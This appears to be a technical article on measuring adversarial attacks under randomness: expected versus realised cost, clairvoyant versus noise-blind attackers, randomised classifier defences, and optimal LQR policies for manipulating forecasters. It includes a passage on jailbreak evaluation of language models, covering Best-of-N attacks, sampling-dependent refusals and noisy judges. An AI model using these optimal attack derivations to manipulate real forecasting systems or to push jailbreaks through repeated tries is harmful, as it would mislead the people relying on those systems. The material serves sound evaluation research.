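# Expected and realised cost in the evaluation of adversarial attacks under random noise

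## Attacks chosen before the noise is known

An adversarial attack is deliberate interference with the inputs or surroundings of a predictive system, intended to cause a particular wrong output. Research began with image classifiers, which can give the wrong answer after a tiny change to a picture, and later extended to time-series forecasters. *INTARG* (2026), a paper on attacks against forecasters, briefly describes this history. Most such systems have some randomness in or around them. An attacker who must act before the random values occur can aim only at a good result on average, while an experiment records the result for the values that did occur. Anyone who ranks attacks or defences by experiment is therefore using the recorded result to draw conclusions about the average.

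A suspected case from April 2026 illustrates this kind of attack. French police were investigating possible tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). An anonymous trader on the betting site Polymarket had bet $119 on an unusually warm day in Paris and made a profit of $21,398. No other station in the area recorded the temperature spike, though police had not established its cause. Anyone heating such a sensor would have to decide how much heat to add without knowing exactly how the air temperature would change in the meantime.

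### The cost of an attack

A made-up warehouse is easier to calculate with. A forecaster predicts tomorrow's temperature there by repeating today's reading, which would be 20 degrees if nothing disturbed it. An attacker wants a forecast of 22. The attacker adds $u$ degrees of warmth, and chance adds a further $w$ degrees, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the forecast comes out at $20 + u + w$. The attacker dislikes missing the target and also dislikes effort, since heating costs money and a large disturbance is easier to notice. One way to put the two on a single scale is

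$$c(u,w) = (u + w - 2)^2 + 0.25\,u^2 .$$

More generally, with $y(u,w)$ for the system's output, $y^{*}$ for the output the attacker wants, $d$ for the distance between them and $e(u)$ for the effort,

$$c(u,w) = d\big(y(u,w),\,y^{*}\big) + \lambda\, e(u),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of effort. The action $u$ may be a single number or a long sequence of moves. The noise $w$ stands for one complete set of random values that occurs in one run of the system, a *noise draw*. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, build their cost in the same way for an attacker who alters the data from which a model is learning: one term for failing to get the model the attacker wants, another for the size of the alterations.

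Three quantities follow from this function. The *expected cost* averages over the whole probability distribution of the noise, the *realised cost* uses the one draw $w_1$ that occurred, and the *mean realised cost* averages over a finite number $n$ of draws:

$$C(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\,[c(u,w)], \qquad c(u,w_1), \qquad \bar{C}_n(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(u,w_i).$$

In the warehouse, the expected cost is $(u-2)^2 + 1 + 0.25u^2$. The constant 1 is the variance of the noise, which does not depend on $u$. The attacker minimises the expected cost by choosing $u = 1.6$, which gives 1.80. The realised cost is then 1.00 if the noise is +1 and 2.60 if it is −1, so no single run has a cost of 1.80. Ten runs in which the noise is −1 seven times have a mean realised cost of 2.12, and another ten runs would probably have a different mean.

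Expected cost is therefore a property of the attack, given a particular system and noise distribution. Realised cost is a property of one run, and mean realised cost is a property of one batch of runs, used to estimate the expected cost. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, explicitly distinguish the two, choosing attacks by expected cost and reporting the "actual realized cost". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a parallel distinction for attacks on language models, using the analogy of a clinical trial. If 65 per cent of patients in the trial survive on a new treatment and 40 per cent on the old one, those rates are facts about the trial's patients and only evidence for the claim that the new treatment is better for patients outside it.

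A lower cost is better for the attacker. Reinforcement learning usually maximises a reward, and attacks on classifiers usually maximise the victim's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. Putting a minus sign in front of either makes it a cost. Zhang and colleagues need the same minus sign for an attacker who wants to push a model away from a good state but not towards any particular bad one. *Fre-CW* (2025), which describes attacks that pull a forecast towards a chosen sequence, limits the size of the disturbance, whereas the warehouse example includes an effort term in the cost. Under a hard limit the cost has no effort term, and comparing two attacks makes sense only if both kept to the same limit.

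### Reacting to noise, and foreseeing it

The warehouse attacker acted once. Many attackers act repeatedly, and they may or may not adjust as they go. A *fixed plan* lists every action in advance. An *attack policy* is a rule that chooses each action from what the attacker has observed so far. Control engineers have long separated the two, under the names open-loop and closed-loop control. Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings*, write $J(U,W)$ for the cost of a sequence of actions $U$ on a sequence of noise values $W$, and the two problems become

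$$\min_{U}\ \mathbb{E}_{W}\,[J(U,W)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{u_0}\mathbb{E}_{w_0}\cdots\min_{u_{N-1}}\mathbb{E}_{w_{N-1}}\,J(U,W).$$

The left side has a single minimisation before any noise occurs, while the right side alternates between minimising and averaging, so each action can depend on the noise that has already occurred.

Suppose the warehouse holds its heat, so that the second day's temperature is the first day's plus whatever the attacker and the noise add, and that only the forecast made on the second day matters. The best fixed plan adds about 0.89 degrees on each day and has an expected cost of about 2.44. The best policy also adds about 0.89 degrees on the first day, but adjusts the second day's addition to the measured temperature, which lowers the expected cost to about 1.64. The whole reduction comes from correcting the first day's noise, since the attacker cannot correct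 the second day's.

*Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) points out that under noise, even a fixed list of decisions no longer leads to a single path of states. When the attacker follows a policy that reacts during the run, the decisions also vary from run to run, and so does the effort, which is constant for a fixed plan. The realised cost $c(\pi,w)$ of a policy $\pi$ must therefore count the effort the attacker actually spent under the noise draw $w$.

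Attackers also differ in what they know about future noise. A *noise-blind* attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the values that will occur. It can still follow a policy, because past noise affects what it observes. A *clairvoyant* attacker, which is an idealisation, knows the entire noise draw before acting. For the one-day warehouse, the clairvoyant's best action is $u = (2-w)/1.25$, and the costs compare as follows.

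| Noise draw | Noise-blind attacker | Clairvoyant attacker |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| Expected cost | 1.80 | 1.00 |

The clairvoyant does at least as well on every single draw and so must do at least as well on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\min_u c(u,w)\Big] \;\le\; \min_u\, \mathbb{E}_w\,[c(u,w)].$$

Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control with Minimal Regret*, prove the corresponding result for linear control systems with quadratic costs. They define a controller's regret as the amount by which its cost exceeds the clairvoyant's on the same disturbance, and they design the controller to minimise its worst-case regret. In the table the regret is 0.80 on both draws, although the noise-blind attacker's own cost differs by 1.60 between them. The regret is exactly constant only because the noise has two symmetrical values. When the two attackers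 face different draws, the clairvoyant can even have the higher cost, since its cost is 1.80 on a draw of −1 and the noise-blind attacker's is only 1.00 on a draw of +1. An experimenter who ran each attacker once, on separate noise, could therefore wrongly conclude that knowing the noise in advance increases the cost.

Real attackers rarely fit either type exactly. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study has to estimate the distribution of future data from what has arrived so far, so it knows less about the distribution than a noise-blind attacker does, but it sees each item of data before deciding how to alter it. Zhang and colleagues use the clairvoyant attacker's cost as a lower bound on the costs of realistic methods. This bound is valid only if the clairvoyant attacker faces the same data and cost function as those methods, and if its problem has been solved well. In image work,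 the attacker often knows the distribution and averages over samples from it, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

### Where the noise enters

The noise in the warehouse came from the *environment*, the part of the world that the victim observes. A learning system's stream of training data is the same kind of noise.

A victim can also randomise its own processing. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies three image classifiers that do this as a defence. One makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and takes a majority vote of the answers. The other two add random noise to the picture and then use a trained model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too.

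Language models add another kind of noise. They compute a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually sample from those probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how often less likely pieces are chosen. A model can therefore refuse a harmful request on one occasion and comply with the same request on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single test misclassifies 7.6 per cent of prompts. Researchers can avoid this noise with greedy decoding, which makes the model always choose the most probable piece. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes greedy decoding as the dominant practice in robustness tests, but criticises it because an attack that works on the greedy output may not work reliably under the sampling that real users encounter.

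Many attack algorithms are themselves random, because they start from a random point or try random variations. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) observe in *The Great Pretender* that Best-of-N, a method that submits $N$ randomly altered versions of a request, produces different versions each time it runs and hence a different success rate. In the notation above, this randomness changes $u$ but not $w$. An evaluation of one finished attack can hold this randomness fixed, but an evaluation of the algorithm that makes attacks has to average over it too.

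Monteuuis and colleagues add that noise can also come from outside the attack and the victim, through the judge that decides whether a response counts as harmful. This judge is often another language model. In their example, seven of ten responses are plainly harmful, and the judge labels each of the three borderline ones harmful half the time. The measured success rate can then be anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent for the same ten responses.

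On a computer, almost all of this noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. Running the same program with the same seed reproduces the same noise draw, and changing the seed gives a new one. Lucas and colleagues made their randomised classifiers deterministic by resetting the seed before every prediction. Controlling the seed does not always remove all variation, however. Monteuuis and colleagues found that some language models gave varying output even under greedy decoding.

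### One try and many

Attacks on classifiers and language models often either succeed or fail. If a success has cost 0 and a failure has cost 1, the realised cost is 0 or 1, and the mean realised cost over repeated draws is the observed failure rate. The expected cost is $1-p$, where $p$ is the attack's *one-try success*, the probability that it succeeds on a single draw. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends estimating $p$ separately for each attack by running the attack many times, since one binary result is weak evidence of how reliable an attack is.

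An attacker who can keep trying cares about something else, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries. If each try meets an independent noise draw and $p$ stays the same, all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the *K-try success* is

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

The chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of tries. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392. Lucas and colleagues reach the same formula from the defender's side, where a classifier that is right with probability $q$ on each try stays right through $N$ tries with probability $q^N$. Both results assume that the tries are independent. Resetting the seed before each try breaks this assumption, because every repeat of the same input then gives the same answer, so repeating it doesn't help the attacker.

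Monteuuis and colleagues instead count an attack as successful only if it succeeds on every try, which under the same assumptions has probability $p^K$. For $p = 0.5$ and ten tries, requiring every try to succeed rather than at least one lowers the attack's probability of success from 0.999 to 0.001.

K-try success for a set of requests cannot be calculated from the average one-try success rate alone, because $p$ differs from one request to another. If every request has $p = 0.1$, at least one of ten tries succeeds on about 65 per cent of them. If half the requests have $p = 0.2$ and the other half have $p = 0$, the average one-try success rate is still 0.1, but at least one of ten tries succeeds on only about 45 per cent of requests.

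With these definitions, we can use the evidence on attacks under noise to address three questions. Why, and by how much, does the cost of a run differ from the cost the attacker planned for? Which of these numbers should a study report, and how should it state the uncertainty? How can a researcher compare two attacks without mistaking a lucky draw for a better attack?

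## Theory: how far a realised cost can lie from the expected cost

A single action under normally distributed noise is simple enough to work out completely. Suppose an attacker wants the output $u+w$ to equal 1 and pays a tenth of the square of the action as effort:

$$c(u,w) = (u+w-1)^2 + 0.1\,u^2 .$$

The noise $w$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Most draws are small, but no draw is too large to occur.

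### One draw cannot rank two attacks

The expected cost is $(u-1)^2 + 0.25 + 0.1u^2$. The best noise-blind action is $u^{*} = 1/1.1$, or about 0.909, and its expected cost is 0.341. The attacker stops short of the target of 1 because closing the remaining gap would increase the effort term by more than it would reduce the squared error. Noise of +0.5 then puts the output 0.409 past the target, while noise of −0.5 leaves it 0.591 short, so the realised cost depends on the sign of the noise. The table compares this action with a weaker attack and with no attack.

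| Action $u$ | Expected cost | Realised cost at $w=+0.5$ | Realised cost at $w=-0.5$ | Draws on which it beats 0.909 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.432 | – |
| 0.6 | 0.446 | 0.046 | 0.846 | 37% |
| 0 | 1.250 | 0.250 | 2.250 | 16% |

The action 0.6 is worse on average, but it gives the better result whenever $w$ exceeds 0.17. An experimenter who tried both actions on one shared draw would therefore prefer 0.6 more than a third of the time. Doing nothing beats the best attack on 16 per cent of draws, because strong positive noise moves the output towards the target on its own.

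The general pattern follows from subtracting one cost from the other. For an action that differs from the best one by $\delta$,

$$c(u^{*}+\delta,w) - c(u^{*},w) = 1.1\,\delta^2 + 2\delta w .$$

The first term is the difference in expected cost, which shrinks with the square of $\delta$. The second term is due to chance and shrinks only in proportion to $\delta$. The worse action therefore has the better realised cost with probability $\Phi(-1.1|\delta|)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\delta = 0.05$, this probability is 48 per cent. One draw cannot reliably rank attacks, and it is least informative when the attacks are nearly equal.

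### The value of foresight

A clairvoyant attacker would choose the best action for each draw. As in the warehouse, this can never raise the expected cost, because the lowest cost on each draw is no higher than the cost of any fixed action, including the best noise-blind one. Foresight lowers the expected cost unless a single action is best on practically every draw.

In the example, the clairvoyant attacker chooses $u=(1-w)/1.1$ and incurs a cost of $(1-w)^2/11$, which averages 0.114. The noise-blind attacker's cost averages 0.341, which is 0.227 higher. Decision theorists call this difference the expected value of perfect information. It is the largest added cost that the attacker would accept to learn the noise before acting.

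On an individual draw the difference is $w^2/1.1$, so foresight is worth nothing when $w = 0$ and 0.91 when $w = \pm 1$. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a weight $\lambda$ on effort, the average difference is $\sigma^2/(1+\lambda)$. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the value of foresight, because an attacker that knows the noise in advance then cancels less of it.

The noise-blind attacker's cost here is three times the clairvoyant's average cost, although no noise-blind attacker could do better. A study that uses the clairvoyant's cost as a benchmark should therefore not attribute the whole gap to a weakness in the attack algorithm.

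### Foresight against a randomised classifier

For an attacker who maximises a loss, the inequality points the other way. Let $\theta$ be the classifier that the victim happens to draw, $x'$ the altered input and $L$ the loss. Then

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_\theta[L(\theta,x')] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_{x'} L(\theta,x')\Big].$$

The left side describes an attacker who knows only the probability of each classifier, and the right side describes one who sees which classifier the victim has drawn. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) defines the adversarial risk of a randomised classifier as the left side averaged over inputs. When a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, this risk is the error rate under the best possible attack that doesn't see the draw.

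Their example places inputs on a line. Half are at 0 and belong to the negative class. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, and these belong to the positive class. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. One classifier labels inputs positive only below −1/2, and the other only above +1/2. The attacker can cause an error on every input against either classifier alone, so each has an adversarial risk of 1.

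Now the victim tosses a fair coin to choose between the classifiers. The attacker can still move every positive input to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. But moving an input from 0 to −1 fools only the first classifier, and moving it to +1 fools only the second. The attack on these inputs therefore works half the time, and the total risk is 3/4. An attacker who saw the coin before moving the inputs would bring the risk back to 1, an increase of 1/4.

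The same reasoning covers any two classifiers. Foresight matters only for inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but has no single alteration that fools both. Call the share of such inputs $s$, and the classifiers' separate adversarial risks $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. A fair coin toss between them has the risk

$$\frac{\eta_1+\eta_2}{2} - \frac{s}{2},$$

where the first term is the clairvoyant attacker's average success and $s/2$ is the value of foresight. The coin toss is safer than the better classifier alone exactly when $s > |\eta_1-\eta_2|$. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves a condition of this kind and adds that, with two classifiers, the defender's best choice is always either a fair coin or no randomness at all. If one classifier is much weaker than the other, the harm from sometimes using it outweighs what the attacker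 loses by not knowing the draw.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds a similar condition for people who change their details to obtain a favourable decision. Randomising helps when they have the resources to game either classifier but not both together, so a good mixture consists of accurate classifiers with different weaknesses.

Knowing a defence's probabilities and knowing its random draw are separate advantages for an attacker. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game and prove that it has no equilibrium if neither side may randomise. Meunier and colleagues allow both sides to randomise and prove that, for bounded losses satisfying a mild continuity condition, the value of the game does not depend on who plays first. An attacker facing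 an optimally randomised defence therefore gains nothing from learning the defender's probabilities first. Learning the draw can still help, as the coin example shows. If an evaluation describes its attacker only as having "full knowledge of the defence", readers cannot tell whether the attacker knows only the probabilities or also the draw.

### Planning over many steps

An attack that lasts many steps combines the problem of unknown noise with the opportunity to correct for past noise. When the system is linear and the cost quadratic, the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), a standard method of control engineering, gives the exact solution. Chen and Zhu use it for an attacker who disturbs an environment to mislead a forecaster. Their state $x_t$ is a list of the environment's recent values together with a constant 1, and it changes according to

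$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B(u_t + w_t).$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the environment evolves, and $B$ adds the action and the noise to the newest value. The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. A further matrix $C$ turns the state into the forecast $Cx_t$, for which the attacker has a target $y_t^{\dagger}$. If only next-day forecasts matter, the attacker minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(Cx_t-y_t^{\dagger})^\top Q_t\,(Cx_t-y_t^{\dagger}) + \lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}u_t^2\right],$$

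where $Q_t$ sets how much each forecast matters.

The solution starts at the end and works backwards. Let $V_t(z)$, the *value function*, be the lowest expected cost from time $t$ onwards when the state is $z$. Nothing remains to pay at the end, so $V_T(z)=0$. Now suppose that the value function one step later is quadratic:

$$V_{t+1}(z) = z^\top P_{t+1}z + z^\top q_{t+1} + r_{t+1}.$$

The attacker at time $t$ pays for the present forecast and then chooses an action $v$, knowing the state but not the coming noise:

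$$V_t(z) = (Cz-y_t^{\dagger})^\top Q_t(Cz-y_t^{\dagger}) + \min_v\Big\{\lambda v^2 + \mathbb{E}\,V_{t+1}(Az+Bv+Bw_t)\Big\}.$$

There is no forecast cost at the starting time, so $Q_0=0$. Write $m=Az+Bv$ for the next state without noise. Terms that contain $w_t$ once average to zero, and the squared term leaves a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}\,V_{t+1}(m+Bw_t) = m^\top P_{t+1}m + m^\top q_{t+1} + r_{t+1} + \sigma^2 B^\top P_{t+1}B .$$

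The last term contains neither the state nor the action. It therefore plays no part in the minimisation, which concerns only a quadratic in $v$:

$$(\lambda + B^\top P_{t+1}B)\,v^2 + (B^\top q_{t+1} + 2B^\top P_{t+1}Az)\,v .$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the optimal action

$$u_t = -\frac{B^\top q_{t+1} + 2B^\top P_{t+1}A x_t}{2(\lambda + B^\top P_{t+1}B)} .$$

Substituting this action back shows that $V_t$ is quadratic too. With $h_t=\lambda+B^\top P_{t+1}B$, its coefficients are

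$$\begin{aligned}
P_t &= C^\top Q_tC + A^\top P_{t+1}A - \frac{A^\top P_{t+1}BB^\top P_{t+1}A}{h_t},\\
q_t &= -2C^\top Q_t y_t^{\dagger} + A^\top q_{t+1} - \frac{A^\top P_{t+1}BB^\top q_{t+1}}{h_t},\\
r_t &= y_t^{\dagger\top}Q_ty_t^{\dagger} + \sigma^2B^\top P_{t+1}B + r_{t+1} - \frac{(B^\top q_{t+1})^2}{4h_t}.
\end{aligned}$$

In Chen and Zhu's appendix, the last term of $r_t$ has a plus sign, but minimising the quadratic gives a minus sign. The error does not affect the policy, because no action depends on $r_t$.

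The noise variance appears only in $r_t$. The same rule, though not the same sequence of actions, is therefore optimal for calm and for turbulent noise, and even for no noise at all. Across the whole attack, noise adds

$$\sigma^2\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}B^\top P_{t+1}B$$

to the expected cost. This sum explains the two-day warehouse, where the noise has variance 1. The second day's noise arrives too late to correct and adds 1, while the first day's adds only 0.2 under the best policy. A fixed plan corrects neither and pays 2 in place of 1.2, which accounts for the whole difference between its expected cost of 2.44 and the policy's 1.64.

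Lall's Stanford lecture notes, *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control*, derive the same structure for general linear systems and interpret each term of the sum. A noise shock adds as much expected cost as starting from a randomly displaced state and correcting the displacement with no further noise.

The result depends on the cost being quadratic. Suppose the attacker in the one-step example has the same effort cost, but the other part of its cost is 1 if $u+w$ is below 1 and 0 otherwise. Without noise, an action of 1 is enough. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the best action is about 1.66, because the attacker needs a safety margin whose size depends on the noise. Attacks that either succeed or fail often have this kind of cost, so ignoring the variance is not generally safe for them.

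### How much reacting and foreseeing are worth

Lall also compares four controllers on a randomly generated system with five state variables, two inputs and 30 steps. The aim is to keep the state near zero with small inputs. Lall runs 1,000 simulations of each controller.

| Controller | Average cost |
|---|---|
| No control | 442.0 |
| Fixed plan, computed as if there were no noise | 423.7 |
| Optimal policy, reacting to the current state | 224.2 |
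| Clairvoyant | 137.6 |

The fixed plan barely improves on doing nothing. Reacting to noise that has already occurred lowers the cost by 199.5, and knowing all future noise lowers it by another 86.6. The proportions would differ in another system, but the comparison shows why an evaluation needs to state whether its attacker can observe the system during the attack.

Real attackers may also know a little of the future, for example from a weather forecast. Liu, Lessard and Seiler (2024), in *Stochastic LQR Design With Disturbance Preview*, calculate the value of such knowledge for a controller that sees the present disturbance and the next $p$ disturbances before it acts. They prove that, over an infinite horizon, its expected cost per step approaches the clairvoyant's geometrically as $p$ grows. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $\rho^{2(p+1)}$, where $\rho < 1$ is the fraction of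 a disturbance's effect that remains after each step under the optimal feedback, in the slowest case.

For the system $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$, with noise of variance 1 and a cost of $x_t^2+u_t^2$ per step, their formula gives an average cost of 1.618 per step without preview. Seeing the present disturbance before acting lowers this to 0.618, seeing one more step lowers it to 0.472, and complete foresight lowers it to 0.447. The present disturbance therefore accounts for about 85 per cent of the reduction that complete foresight achieves. Seeing distant noise in advance helps little here because the controller has time to correct it after it occurs. Long previews would help more in a system that recovers slowly.

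### The spread and tail of realised cost

The recursion gives the expected cost, but an experiment records values scattered around it. Suppose that the attacker follows any linear rule, $u_t=K_tx_t+k_t$. Every state and every action is then a constant plus a weighted sum of noise values, and squaring them gives a realised cost of the form

$$c(w) = a + 2b^\top w + w^\top M w .$$

Here $w$ lists all the noise values of the run, $a$ is the cost of a run without noise, and the vector $b$ and symmetric matrix $M$ depend on the system and the attacker's rule. If the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $S$, the mean and variance are

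$$\mathbb{E}[c] = a + \operatorname{tr}(MS), \qquad \operatorname{Var}[c] = 4b^\top S b + 2\operatorname{tr}\big((MS)^2\big),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The mean follows because $b^\top w$ averages to zero. The first part of the variance comes from the linear term. The second comes from the fourth moment of Gaussian noise, $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top Mw)^2] = [\operatorname{tr}(MS)]^2 + 2\operatorname{tr}((MS)^2)$, after subtracting the squared mean. The linear and quadratic terms have no covariance, because it would consist of odd moments, which are zero for a symmetric distribution.

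In the one-step example, the best noise-blind action has $a=0.091$, $b=-0.091$ and $M=1$. The realised cost has a variance of 0.133 and a standard deviation of 0.365, which is larger than the expected cost of 0.341. Its distribution is also far from symmetric, with a median of 0.200. The realised cost is below the expected cost in 68 per cent of draws, but in one draw in twenty it exceeds 1.07, over three times the expected cost. A researcher who runs an attack once will therefore usually record a result that makes the attack look better than it is.

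This long right tail arises because the noise enters as a square. The realised cost cannot fall below the effort already spent, 0.083, but it has no upper limit. For quadratic costs in general, the third central moment is

$$8\operatorname{tr}\big((MS)^3\big) + 24\,b^\top SMSb ,$$

which is positive whenever the cost penalises deviations in the usual way, so the distribution always leans to the right.

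More noise values do not necessarily reduce the relative spread. If the cost adds up $n$ independent squares of equal average size, the standard deviation of the noise's contribution is $\sqrt{2/n}$ times its mean, which is 141 per cent for one square and 20 per cent for fifty. But if shocks accumulate uncorrected and the cost depends only on the final output, they are summed before being squared, so the effective $n$ is 1 however long the run.

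*Mean and variance of the LQG cost function* (Bijl, van Wingerden and colleagues, 2016) derives exact formulas for the variance of the cost in continuous time. The cost is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, so it follows a generalised noncentral chi-square distribution. The density of this distribution has no known formula, so estimates of the tail rely on approximation or simulation. *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR* (Teng, Wang and Gao, 2026) derives the variance for discrete time steps over an infinite horizon, with later costs counting for less. Its formula separates the squared shocks from the interaction between each shock and the state the system was already heading towards. The interaction arises because a shock that pushes the system further off course adds more to the cost than an equal shock that pushes it back.

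Teng and colleagues also show how much the spread depends on the shape of the noise. They simulate an idealised cooling system for a data centre under four kinds of noise with the same covariance. The expected cost depends only on the covariance, so it is the same for all four. The variance of the realised cost is 502 for uniform noise, 1,169 for Gaussian noise, 2,532 for Student's *t* noise and 2,842 for Laplace noise. The last two are higher because those kinds of noise produce more extreme values. The warehouse's two-valued noise is at the opposite extreme. Its square is always 1, so the quadratic term adds no variance and the standard deviation of the realised cost is 0.80. Gaussian noise of the same variance would raise it to 1.62 and leave the expected cost at 1.80. An evaluator who assumes the wrong kind of noise can therefore calculate an attack's expected cost correctly but get the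 error bars wrong.

### Why reacting to noise changes the spread

Adding a second step to the one-step example shows how feedback changes the distribution. Let the cost be

$$(u_1+w_1+u_2+w_2-1)^2 + 0.1\,(u_1^2+u_2^2),$$

with both noise values independent and of standard deviation 0.5. The best fixed plan sets both actions to 0.476. The best policy starts with the same first action and then chooses the second after observing $w_1$. The clairvoyant attacker knows both noise values from the start.

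| Attacker | Expected cost | Standard deviation of realised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 0.548 | 0.710 |
| Reacting policy | 0.320 | 0.364 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.071 | 0.075 |

All three attackers would take the same actions if the noise happened to be zero, so they have the same $a$. They also have the same $b$, because small changes to the actions around an optimal plan have no first-order effect on its cost. The attackers differ only in $M$:

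$$M_{\text{plan}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
M_{\text{policy}}=\frac{1}{11}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&11\end{pmatrix},\qquad
M_{\text{clairvoyant}}=\frac{1}{21}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left entry is the weight on the square of the first shock. It is 1 under the fixed plan and 1/11 under the policy, which uses feedback to correct most of the error this shock causes. Of that 1/11, 10/121 comes from the effort of making the correction and 1/121 from the error that remains. The policy cannot correct the second shock, so its weight stays at 1.

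Reacting can also widen the spread. Suppose the attacker overcorrects by making the second action twice the remaining distance. The first shock then reappears at full size with its sign reversed, and the correction adds its own cost. Whatever the first action, the standard deviation is at least 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the fixed plan.

The policy with the lowest expected cost does not generally have the smallest spread in realised cost. In a steering model studied by Teng and colleagues, the controller with the lowest expected cost, 143, has a realised cost with a variance of about 630. A light penalty on variance reduces it to about 220 but raises the expected cost to about 185. As the penalty grows, the whole distribution shifts towards higher costs and its tail becomes lighter.

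Because of this trade-off, a controller with a lower expected cost can produce extreme costs more often. Bijl and colleagues compare a controller with the lowest possible expected cost, 154.4, with one designed for low variance, whose expected cost is 187.5. In 250,000 simulations, the cost exceeded 1,500 in 0.091 per cent of runs with the first controller and 0.059 per cent with the second, or about 1.5 times as often with the first. For an attacker who must avoid a rare failure with a very high cost, such as one that would reveal the attack, the policy with the higher expected cost may be the better choice.

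## Theory: errors from planning with sampled or assumed noise

Averaging over enough draws removes the scatter in realised costs, but not errors that are always in the same direction. These errors arise when an attacker plans with a sample of the noise, its mean, or a mistaken assumption about its distribution, and an evaluator then treats the score calculated during planning as the result.

### Scoring an attack on the draws that built it

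In the one-step example the attacker could minimise the expected cost exactly. More often an attacker can only sample $n$ noise draws and minimise the average cost over them, as in EOT. With $\bar w$ for the mean of the sampled noise values, that average is

$$\bar C_n(u) = (u+\bar w-1)^2 + 0.1u^2 + s^2, \qquad s^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (w_i-\bar w)^2 .$$

The minimising action is $u_n=(1-\bar w)/1.1$. It differs from the best action, 0.909, because the attacker corrects for the sample mean as though the same mean would occur again. Substituting $u_n$ gives an apparent cost of $(1-\bar w)^2/11+s^2$. The sample mean has variance $0.25/n$ and $s^2$ averages $0.25(1-1/n)$, so

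$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar C_n(u_n)\big] = \frac{1+0.25/n}{11} + 0.25\Big(1-\frac1n\Big) = 0.341-\frac{0.227}{n}.$$

The true expected cost of $u_n$ is higher than 0.341. An action that misses the best one by $\delta$ costs $1.1\delta^2$ more on average, and here $\delta=-\bar w/1.1$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(u_n)\big] = 0.341+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\bar w^2]}{1.1} = 0.341+\frac{0.227}{n}.$$

| Sampled draws $n$ | Average apparent cost | Average true expected cost |
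|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.568 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.386 |
| 25 | 0.332 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.339 | 0.343 |

With one draw, the apparent cost equals the clairvoyant attacker's average, because an attacker who optimises and is scored on the same draw has in effect known the noise in advance. The 0.227 in both formulas is the value of foresight from the same example.

Stochastic programming, the study of optimisation under randomness, has a name for this procedure, *sample average approximation*, and a general proof that its apparent cost is too low. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs*, show that

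$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_u \bar C_n(u)\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_u \bar C_{n+1}(u)\Big] \le \min_u C(u).$$

The right-hand inequality holds for the same reason as the clairvoyant attacker's advantage. To prove the left-hand one, we write the average over $n+1$ draws as the average of $n+1$ smaller averages, each leaving out one draw. Minimising each smaller average separately gives a result at least as low as choosing one action for all of them. Neither step requires a smooth or convex cost, so the result also covers attacks on neural networks, provided the attacker finds the global minimum.

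How fast the bias shrinks depends on the problem. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, analyse a broad class of problems in which it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, as it does here. They add that optimising on a sample can overfit badly when the decision has many dimensions. An attack that can alter thousands of pixels may therefore need far more draws than one with a single adjustable number. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) reports numerical cases in which the bias shrinks slowly and can still be significant with large samples.

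A larger sample reduces the size of the optimism, but over-optimistic scores remain common. In the one-step example with five draws, the apparent cost is below the true expected cost of the chosen action about three times in four. That proportion falls towards one half as $n$ grows, because the bias shrinks faster than the sampling scatter. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) makes the general point that the probability of an over-optimistic score does not vanish as the sample grows.

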